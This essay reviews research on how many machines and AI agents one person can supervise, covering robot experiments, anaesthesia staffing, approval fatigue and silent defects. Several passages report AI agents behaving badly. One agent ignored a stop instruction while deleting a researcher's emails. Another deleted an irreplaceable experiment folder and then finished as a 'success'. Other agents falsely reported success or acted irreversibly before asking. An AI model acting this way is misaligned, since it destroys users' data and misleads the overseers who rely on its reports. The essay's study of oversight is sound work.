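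Both tasks were artificial, so the figures don't transfer directly to robots or invoices. The delay can be longer in practice because a supervisor has more to remember about each machine. Papallas and Dogar's operator, for instance, took longer on average over each robot when there were four. In the earlier example, where each machine runs for 60 minutes and each exception takes two, an extra 30 seconds per exception to work out what happened would cut fan-out from 31 machines to 25.

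Machines can avoid some of this burden by sending the supervisor a specific question, as Waymo's cars do. A queue also lets people finish with one machine before starting on the next, whereas an alarm that demands an immediate response interrupts them. The second machine then has to wait, which is fine for a warehouse robot but may not be for a machine that a patient depends on.

### Experiments that varied the number of machines

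Several experiments have tested how many machines a person can control. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulations, adding robots brought diminishing returns beyond about eight per person. Olsen and Wood thought this number would depend heavily on the task. Their own races support this, since the number of robots people kept active changed with the maze and the display.

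In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues had people search a simulated disaster area for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. The participants had to plan the robots' routes and operate their cameras. They did better with 8 robots than with 4, but worse with 12 than with 8. Idle robots would not have lowered performance, so the extra four took attention away from the others.

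Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a more automated system. Forty-two US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew themselves. They redirected missiles when urgent new targets appeared, while also handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain pointed out that air traffic controllers also do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

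The machines in all three experiments needed frequent decisions from the person, so the limit of about a dozen doesn't necessarily apply to machines that need far fewer, such as a warehouse robot that stops once an hour. The experiments also tested only a few different numbers of machines, so the missile operators' limit could lie anywhere between 12 and 16.

Becker and colleagues showed that one person can control many more robots as a group than they could instruct separately. In more than 11,000 online sessions, volunteers completed various tasks with simulated robots that all received the same command. In one task, they used between 1 and 500 robots to push an object through a maze, and they were fastest with about 130.

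People also finished a task faster when the screen showed only the group's average position and spread than when it showed every robot. They were slowest when the screen drew an outline around the whole group, because a single robot stuck behind an obstacle stretched the outline and hid where most of the others were. This is good evidence for simple displays if the aim is to move the group, but a supervisor looking for silent errors needs to find individual stragglers, which an average conceals.

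### Where the 70% guideline comes from

The advice to keep people busy no more than 70% of the time comes mainly from research on air traffic control and military simulations. Studies of controllers, including Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis, proposed a limit of this kind. Cummings and Guerlain later found that it fitted their missile operators, and suggested that employers could use it to estimate how many people a system needs.

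The evidence supports a limit somewhere near 70% for jobs like these. Cummings and Guerlain tested only three numbers of missiles, so they couldn't distinguish a limit of 70% from one of 65% or 75%. The busiest operators also had the most missiles to track, so the number of missiles, rather than how busy they were, may have caused some of the decline. It is also hard to know whether a limit found in a short simulation holds for an eight-hour shift.

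Queueing is another reason to leave people some spare time, but it doesn't justify a 70% threshold either. In the machine-repair model, machines wait longer as the person gets busier, without any sudden jump.

Utilisation doesn't include time spent just watching machines, so 70% is probably too high for a job that relies on continuous monitoring, such as a self-checkout attendant's. An average of 70% can also be too high if most exceptions arrive in the same busy hour.

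### Anaesthesiologists covering several operations

The best evidence that giving a supervisor more to oversee can cause harm comes from hospitals. In the most common arrangement in the United States, an anaesthesiologist directs other anaesthesia staff in several operating rooms at once. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, examined the records of major operations at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering during that patient's surgery.

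They then matched patients by health, type of operation and hospital, which left 578,815 patients to compare. The outcome was death within 30 days or a major complication affecting the heart, lungs, digestive system or urinary system, or involving bleeding or infection.

| Operations covered at once, on average | Patients | Adjusted rate of death or major complications |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
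| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

Another 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who was covering only their operation. Compared with the first row, the rate was 4% higher in the second and 14% higher in the third. Both increases were statistically significant, though the 4% increase only narrowly so. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* adds that the odds of a bad outcome were 10% higher in the third row than in the second.

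If the staffing caused these differences, moving an anaesthesiologist from directing one or two operations to three or four would harm about one extra patient in 145. The risk to any one patient is small, but Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that millions of patients have an anaesthesiologist who is directing more than two operations.

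The study can't prove that staffing was the cause, because nobody assigned the ratios at random. A hospital that is short of anaesthesiologists on a given day may be short of nurses too, and Burns and colleagues could match patients only on what the records contained. The bias could also run the other way if managers give an anaesthesiologist with a very sick patient fewer other rooms, which would make high ratios look safer than they are.

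Another weakness is that the outcome combines very different events, from death to infection, and anaesthesia may have little effect on some of them. It also relies on diagnosis codes from hospital discharge records. The study covered only certain types of surgery and left out operations in which trainee doctors did much of the anaesthesia. Kheterpal says researchers need to replicate the findings.

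Even if the findings hold up, they don't establish how many machines one person can supervise, because a trained person, often a nurse anaesthetist, stays in every operating room throughout. That person can notice trouble, start treating it and call the anaesthesiologist with a clear account of what is wrong. A machine that can't do those things would presumably need closer supervision. However, the study suggests that having skilled people in the room doesn't fully make up for dividing their supervisor's attention among several rooms.

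One possible reason is that several patients may need the anaesthesiologist at once. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of supervision ratios by anesthesiologists on first-case starts*, analysed a year of records from one hospital to see when the critical parts of operations would have overlapped. Even with two rooms per anaesthesiologist, there would have been at least one lapse in supervision on 35% of days. Most lapses came before 8 a.m., because the day's first operations all started together. Staggering the start times would reduce this small daily surge in demand without adding staff.

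Abouleish and Stead replied that real hospitals avoid many such lapses. Anaesthesiologists cover for one another, and a team can delay an operation until somebody is free. A pool of remote assistants brings the same benefit to a robotaxi fleet. In hospitals, it means the 35% figure probably overstates how often patients went without supervision. But delaying an operation has drawbacks, and cover is hardest to find when every operating room is starting at once.

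Studies of other hospital work have given mixed results. *Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* (2019) compared overlapping and non-overlapping operations and found no significant difference in deaths or complications overall. Among high-risk patients, though, 5.8% died when operations overlapped, compared with 4.7% when they didn't. Using a single supervision ratio for easy and difficult cases could hide this kind of difference.

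*Association of ICU patient-to-clinician ratios with mortality across two US health systems* (Gershengorn, Anesi and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,036 intensive care patients and found no significant link between deaths and the number of patients per doctor, which averaged 9.3. The study averaged the ratio over each patient's whole stay, which could hide a few badly overstretched shifts. *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria* cites a French study of individual shifts, which found that deaths doubled when doctors had more than 14 patients instead of fewer than eight. The same review says that US studies have consistently found no link, so differences in how researchers measure the ratio may not fully explain the conflicting results.

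### When supervisors have too little to do

Having very little to do also makes people worse at supervising. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people oversaw simulated vehicles that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted for almost half of the four-hour session.

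Four of the five best performers spent more than a third of the time distracted, and the second-best did almost as well as the best by checking on the vehicles at intervals. Checking at intervals may be a more realistic aim than four hours of unbroken attention, if nothing serious can happen between checks.

Adding supervisors can therefore solve one problem and create another. For example, reserve staff who spend most of their time waiting for a power cut might be slow to react when one happens. Halving the number of machines per person also halves the number of failures each person sees, so they get less practice at handling them.

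A second person watching the same machine may help less than one would expect. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were just as likely as people working alone to overlook problems that the automation hadn't flagged. Two people who each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but people looking at the same screen can be misled in the same way, and each may assume that the other is checking. An employer would probably gain more from a second reviewer who works separately and uses different information.

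Mackworth's results favour short watches with breaks, but when supervisors rotate, the one taking over may not know what has just happened. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, a 2026 analysis that combined eight studies, found that deaths and complications were 44% more likely when one member of the anaesthesia staff handed over to another during an operation. The results varied enormously between studies, and long or difficult operations are more likely to need a handover, so the true effect could be much smaller. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System* cites similar evidence from 927 bowel operations, in which patients who had additional anaesthesiologists suffered more complications, though difficult cases may have needed the extra doctors.

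Volunteers in Parasuraman and colleagues' study overlooked failures when they had other tasks to do, so filling a supervisor's idle time with unrelated work may be risky. Work that involves the same machines, such as checking a sample of finished jobs, might be better. It would keep supervisors occupied and familiar with how the machines behave, and perhaps turn up a few silent errors.

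## How well do people oversee AI agents today?

People who oversee AI agents have many of the same weaknesses as people who watch radar screens or search X-rays. They approve nearly every action an agent proposes. In three experiments from 2026, participants let through between 40% and 86% of the unauthorised actions, dangerous commands or defects that researchers had planted. Each participant supervised one agent at a time, so the results don't show how well someone would supervise ten.

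Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Before an agent started, the developers set limits on what it was allowed to do and worked out a plan with it. They could step in while it worked, but rarely watched it live. They talked most about reviewing the finished work.

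The preparation can take a lot of time. Some developers split large jobs into small pieces that were easier to check, or kept lists of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone. The usual way employers calculate utilisation would leave out this work because it is neither an exception nor a review. All 17 developers used agents regularly, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews are good evidence that these habits exist but not of how common they are.

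### Approving each action

Many agents ask the user for approval before taking an action that could do damage, such as running a command or deleting a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests from its coding agent. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more closely, or plans may leave more room for disagreement. The high approval rate for individual requests doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

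Changes to the settings are clearer evidence that people tire of approving commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, sometimes because the alternative was reviewing hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request left out information the user needed. For example, an agent might ask for permission to run a file called setup.py without showing what the code inside would do, so even an attentive reviewer couldn't make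 a good decision.

Approving every action is also becoming less common. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check uses a second AI model to examine risky actions and block those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then usually looks for a safer approach. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

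### Watching and interrupting

Even before this change, experienced users more often let agents work without any approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users did this in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

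Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many turns needed one. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, they had enough help to carry on alone.

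Most turns are too short to need much watching, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest turns are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

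The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues seldom watched their agents closely, perhaps because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent rarely got it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents generate text about six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Someone watching even one agent live can therefore read only part of its output.

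An interruption can also come too late. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when told to.

Agents outside Claude Code are harder to study. Anthropic estimates that people have some involvement in 73% of the actions that agents take through its public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. The share is 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people appear to supervise harder work less. An AI model made these estimates from individual actions, so they leave out any review that happened later.

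Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed systems had a limit of ten steps, which suggests that many companies still give their agents little autonomy. But a step might be a quick search or an hour of computation, so we can infer little from the limit about how often a supervisor has to act.

### Running several agents at once

Developers have started to run several agents in parallel, mainly to avoid sitting idle while one works. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their own company, Microsoft, who already worked this way. Eight of them typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. The most anyone had run at once on their own computer was eight, although one developer also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

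Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer with similar habits, who usually opens three or four sessions and checks on them when necessary. The engineer goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

These numbers are far below the 20 or more robots or cars that some remote operators cover, probably because developers do more for each agent. They decide what it should do, answer its questions and judge the result. They also have to keep agents from interfering with one another. One developer found that when two agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

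People lost track of their agents even when they ran only three or four. Some developers didn't notice that an agent was waiting for an answer, much as Cummings and Mitchell's volunteers failed to notice idle drones. One couldn't remember what instructions an agent in another window had received. Another, who ran five or six at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

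All 14 were experienced users, and Long and colleagues recruited only people who often ran more than two sessions. Three is therefore typical for enthusiasts at one company, and it reflects what they found convenient. Nobody checked how many errors these users missed when running three agents compared with one.

### Reviewing finished work

An agent's code can be harder to review than one's own. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood the agent's code only superficially, that there was a lot of it, and that they had to review everything again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. One developer still read every line of important code. Others took shortcuts, such as trusting code that passed its tests or assuming that the agent had followed its plan.

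The October 2026 experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows how such shortcuts can fail. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

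People readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail. Of the 71 silent defects (those that didn't make the checks fail) with a result, they found and fixed only 28, or 39%, and this rate varied widely between tasks.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Share who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 8% | 4.08 |
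| List who attended each class | Dropped people from all but one of their classes | 25% | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's latest status | Kept the first reading listed, even if a later one existed | 33% | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 50% | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

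The last column shows how confident participants were that their final solution met every requirement. Confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 while the detection rate ranged from 8% to 75%. In 79% of the cases where people missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5. An employer can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the automatic tests, but they examined something the task specifically required in only 40. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognised it in 30. In the billing task, for instance, rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

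Programming skill and time spent both seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although there were only six or seven people in each group. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it. But an employer who timed only the quick reviews could conclude that one person can check ten tasks an hour, when someone working carefully can check five or six.

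Feedback may help people fix silent defects. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, reviewers would be less likely to catch an error after a long run of good work.

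The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects, so the detection rates may not apply to large software projects. Reviewing a long piece of work could well be harder, because the original mistake may be far from the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and found that the typical error began about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the final failure. A reviewer could in principle have found this evidence by reading the record, but not by looking only at the final answer.

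Better displays don't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Such a display could still let one person review more work, as long as the employer doesn't mistake the extra confidence for greater accuracy.

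### Do more approvals make agents safer?

Requiring an extra approval makes an agent safer only if the person refuses dangerous actions, and people often don't. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

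Adding human review to the automated check would have helped very little. People refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. People were also less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed than those it caught, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because testers who approve everything without reading it also get through more requests.

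The study supports a product that Anthropic sells. The testers also had little to lose by approving, since the code wasn't theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the results, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but still wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about how well the software resists malicious instructions.

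Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen different modes for different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

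The automated check makes mistakes too. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Yan tested three approval methods on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only the ten that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unauthorised ones. The third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

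| How people gave permission | Requests per person | Total time per person | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Approved actions flagged by a model | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The rules settled few decisions in advance, because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were then asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

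With 10 requests to review instead of 18, people spent about 12 seconds on each, up from eight, but blocked a slightly smaller share of the unauthorised actions. The whole task took only a couple of minutes, so this result doesn't rule out approval fatigue. But it suggests that sending people fewer requests isn't enough by itself to make them judge each one better.

People blocked far more in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's, even though they might have welcomed some of the unauthorised actions. One likely reason is that more than a third of the assistant's actions were unauthorised, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. Yan's participants also only had to supervise, while the testers were trying to finish coding work. People who use agents at work normally face both rare problems and competing tasks.

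Approvals are therefore most useful for a few decisions that people have the time and information to judge. Asking for many more approvals can do harm. Developers often train AI models on people's responses, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could create a feedback loop that reinforces poor oversight.

### A simulation of reviewers who tire

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a simulation to estimate how many of an agent's actions should go to a reviewer who gets tired. A program scores each action's risk, lets those below a threshold run automatically, and sends the rest to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold makes the program less likely to let a dangerous action run, but it gives the reviewer more to check and so makes them more likely to approve one by mistake.

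In one version, the reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews. Up to that point, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%:

$$\text{chance of catching} = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times (\text{reviews so far} - 25)\big)$$

The chance reaches 20% after 65 reviews. Turan tested 125 actions, so if all of them go to the reviewer, nearly half arrive when the reviewer is at their worst, and 57% of the dangerous actions get through. At the best threshold, 64% of actions go to the reviewer and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. Turan counted 83 of the actions as dangerous, so using that threshold stops about 12 more of them than sending every action to the reviewer.

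| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 helps slightly more than finding the best threshold. Adding a second reviewer could help even more. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the formula implies that one person who reviewed everything would miss about 52% of them, while two people who split the list would each miss about 23%. (Turan's own figure of 57% for one reviewer is higher because it depends on the order of the actions.)

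An employer can't use these numbers to decide how many actions to send to a real person. Turan assumed the fatigue curve without testing human reviewers, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that assumption. The curve doesn't account for breaks. It also starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If people miss that many while fresh, protecting them from fatigue can stop only a few more dangerous actions, and the quality of the automated filter matters much more.

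Turan also chose the 125 actions to be hard to judge, and two-thirds of them were dangerous. In ordinary work nearly all actions are safe, so a program could probably let many more run without review. People may disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan was the only person who labelled the 125 actions, and when three AI models played reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the most cautious rated 45 of them safe, while the most lenient rated 87 safe.

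The simulation does illustrate why a company should judge its oversight system by how many dangerous actions get through rather than by how many actions its staff review. A system that sends every action to staff would get a perfect score on the number reviewed, even if the staff had stopped reading.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have assigned people different numbers of AI agents and measured how many errors they caught. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because employers need that measurement to decide how many agents one person should supervise. Researchers have run such experiments with robots, missiles and drones, but those machines didn't produce pages of plausible work that might contain a hidden mistake.

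Long and colleagues gave 16 developers two sets of six programming jobs, one to do with ordinary tools and the other with a dashboard that helped plan the work and showed which agents needed attention. With the dashboard, the developers completed 63% more jobs per minute and ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.31 with ordinary tools. They thought they could comfortably supervise four agents in future with the dashboard and 2.6 with ordinary tools.

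But the participants chose how many agents to run, so the experiment can't show how an extra agent affected the quality of their supervision. They also didn't have to review the code. The researchers checked that each finished job matched a real change to the software, which is a much easier test than looking for silent defects. With the dashboard, participants noticed far more reliably when an agent had finished or needed them, but they felt no more in control of the agents and no better at correcting them. There is no evidence that the dashboard made the agents' mistakes easier to find.

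Other researchers have varied what reviewers see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for instance, divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Researchers could test supervision ratios the same way by randomly assigning people one, three or six agents, planting the same silent defects in the agents' work, and recording how many each person caught and how long each review took.

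Until someone measures how well people oversee several agents at once, estimates have to start from studies of people overseeing one. Those studies probably overstate how well a person would do with several, since switching between agents takes time and people lose track of what each one is doing.

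## Which lessons from deployed automation apply to AI agents?

One remote assistant can cover many robotaxis because a car usually requests help when it is uncertain, waits for the answer and needs only a few seconds of help, and because most cars need help at different times. AI agents share these traits on only some tasks. Agents can also take irreversible actions, and their mistakes often go unnoticed. The number of robotaxis per assistant is therefore a reasonable starting point only for tasks where agents share these traits.

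### Does the agent know when it needs help?

Suppose a company asks an agent how many quick pit stops a racing team made last season, but nobody has defined "quick." The agent should ask what cutoff to use. If it picks three seconds without telling anyone, the company gets a number that looks as reliable as any other.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with gaps or contradictions of this kind, and agents could ask a simulated person questions. Four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information from the start. When they had to discover what was missing and ask for it, the best model solved 39% of the database tasks and the worst 5%, and on programming tasks the best solved 9%.

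The scoring was strict. Each task had three to five gaps, and an agent had to resolve all of them. In a typical task with four gaps, an agent that noticed 80% of gaps would find all four only 41% of the time. But the results for individual questions were also poor. The best model on the database tasks uncovered 61% of the gaps, and only 54% of its questions were relevant. Its supervisor would waste time on nearly half its questions and never hear about two-fifths of the gaps. This weakness may shrink, because Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which also raised its success rate.

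Agents also need to recognise when they should not act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. On average, the models passed 81% of the first kind and 59% of the second, and a model's score on one kind did little to predict its score on the other. In 18% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but didn't refuse or ask either. A supervisor who relies on agents to request help would not learn that such an agent had stopped.

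An employer might instead ask for a confidence score and send only the doubtful work to a person. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such scores on 100 programming tasks, using a second copy of each of three models to judge the first copy's finished work. The models' average estimates of success were 61% to 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the solutions worked.

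A manager could correct for scores that were consistently too high, but these scores also barely separated good work from bad. Given one solution that worked and one that didn't, the models would score the working one higher 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Having a person review the lowest-scoring work would be little better than having them review a random sample. All these tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so current agents may do better.

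### Why silent errors matter most

A mistake that an agent doesn't recognise often causes no later crash or failed test. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct by itself. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

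Some agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the apps they were using. In one set of tasks, agents designed to declare when they had finished falsely reported success in 76% of their failures.

The exception rate, which is how often an agent asks for help, is a misleading guide to how many agents a person can supervise because it leaves out silent errors, the mistakes an agent doesn't flag. Suppose an office is choosing among three invoice agents, and its supervisor can answer 160 requests in the time each agent takes to process 100 invoices.

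| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices it would get wrong without help, per 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Requests for help, per 100 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Silent errors, per 100 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Agents per person, if requests set the limit | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Silent errors across all those agents | 40 | 640 | 0 |

Agents B and C have the same exception rate, but C is capable and B doesn't detect most of its mistakes. If the office replaced A with B and raised the ratio of agents to supervisors to match the lower exception rate, each supervisor would have four times as many agents, and each agent would make four times as many silent errors. Each supervisor would therefore be responsible for 16 times as many silent errors.

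To tell B from C, the office has to check finished invoices that the agent didn't ask about. A random sample of 40 of these invoices from agent B would have about a 97% chance of including an error. The checker would still have to spot the error, which people reviewing agents' work often fail to do.

### Does stopping make things safe?

A traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent stops before cancelling, the traveller keeps the original seat, but if it stops after cancelling and before booking, the traveller may have no seat. When Liu and colleagues set a task like this with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

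A pause is therefore safe at some points in a task and harmful at others, much as a robotaxi can wait safely at the kerb but not at a blacked-out junction in San Francisco. Agents have an advantage because their designers can often reorder the steps. An agent that reserves a new seat before cancelling the old one can wait for an answer without stranding anyone.

Agents can also do other work while they wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that rely on one person for answers. Each agent can ask a question, search old records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. They found that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, because the person may answer before the agent runs out of things to do. In simulations, coordinating the agents' questions reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches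 and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that each agent knows what information it lacks, which Trinh and colleagues' results make doubtful.

### Can a person grasp the situation in seconds?

Wang and colleagues give an example of two coding agents waiting for the same person. The first is preparing a daily sales report and needs to be told which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The second is building an online checkout and needs to be told whether customers can use a coupon and a loyalty discount together. Someone who knows the business could answer both questions in seconds without reading any code, so they resemble a Waymo car's request.

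If the first agent instead finished the report and asked whether it was correct, the person might have to trace the figures back through the code. Handling time depends on when an agent asks as well as what it asks, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' coding runs, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. By the time an agent notices a problem, a person may have to work back through many faulty steps to find the first.

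### Can someone undo the agent's actions?

In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the disk filled up while an agent was building a software project. The agent deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. It then finished the project, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

An audit of all the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. In nearly all cases the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk. A simple keyword search missed 77% of these actions, so an employer can't rely on a list of forbidden words to catch them. Liu and colleagues also found that models were no more likely to hold back when a task required changing something than when it only required a report.

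People can make many tasks reversible before the agent starts. An agent that works on a copy of the files can delete the wrong folder without doing lasting damage, and an office can hold payments until the evening. Neither method works for an email to a customer, which the agent can't take back once the customer has read it.

### Do agents fail independently?

Suppose Dana's twenty invoice agents all receive the same faulty instruction, to deduct a discount for paying within 30 days when the contracts allow only ten. The agents may keep working without sending any requests for help, unlike twenty robots stopped by a power cut, which would send a rush of them. Together the agents prepare 120 payments an hour, so they could prepare 480 in a four-hour morning before anyone noticed the error.

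Dana could find the mistake by checking a random sample of finished payments, as with a customer-service bot's transcripts. She could then correct all twenty agents with one change, though she would still have to fix the payments they had already made.

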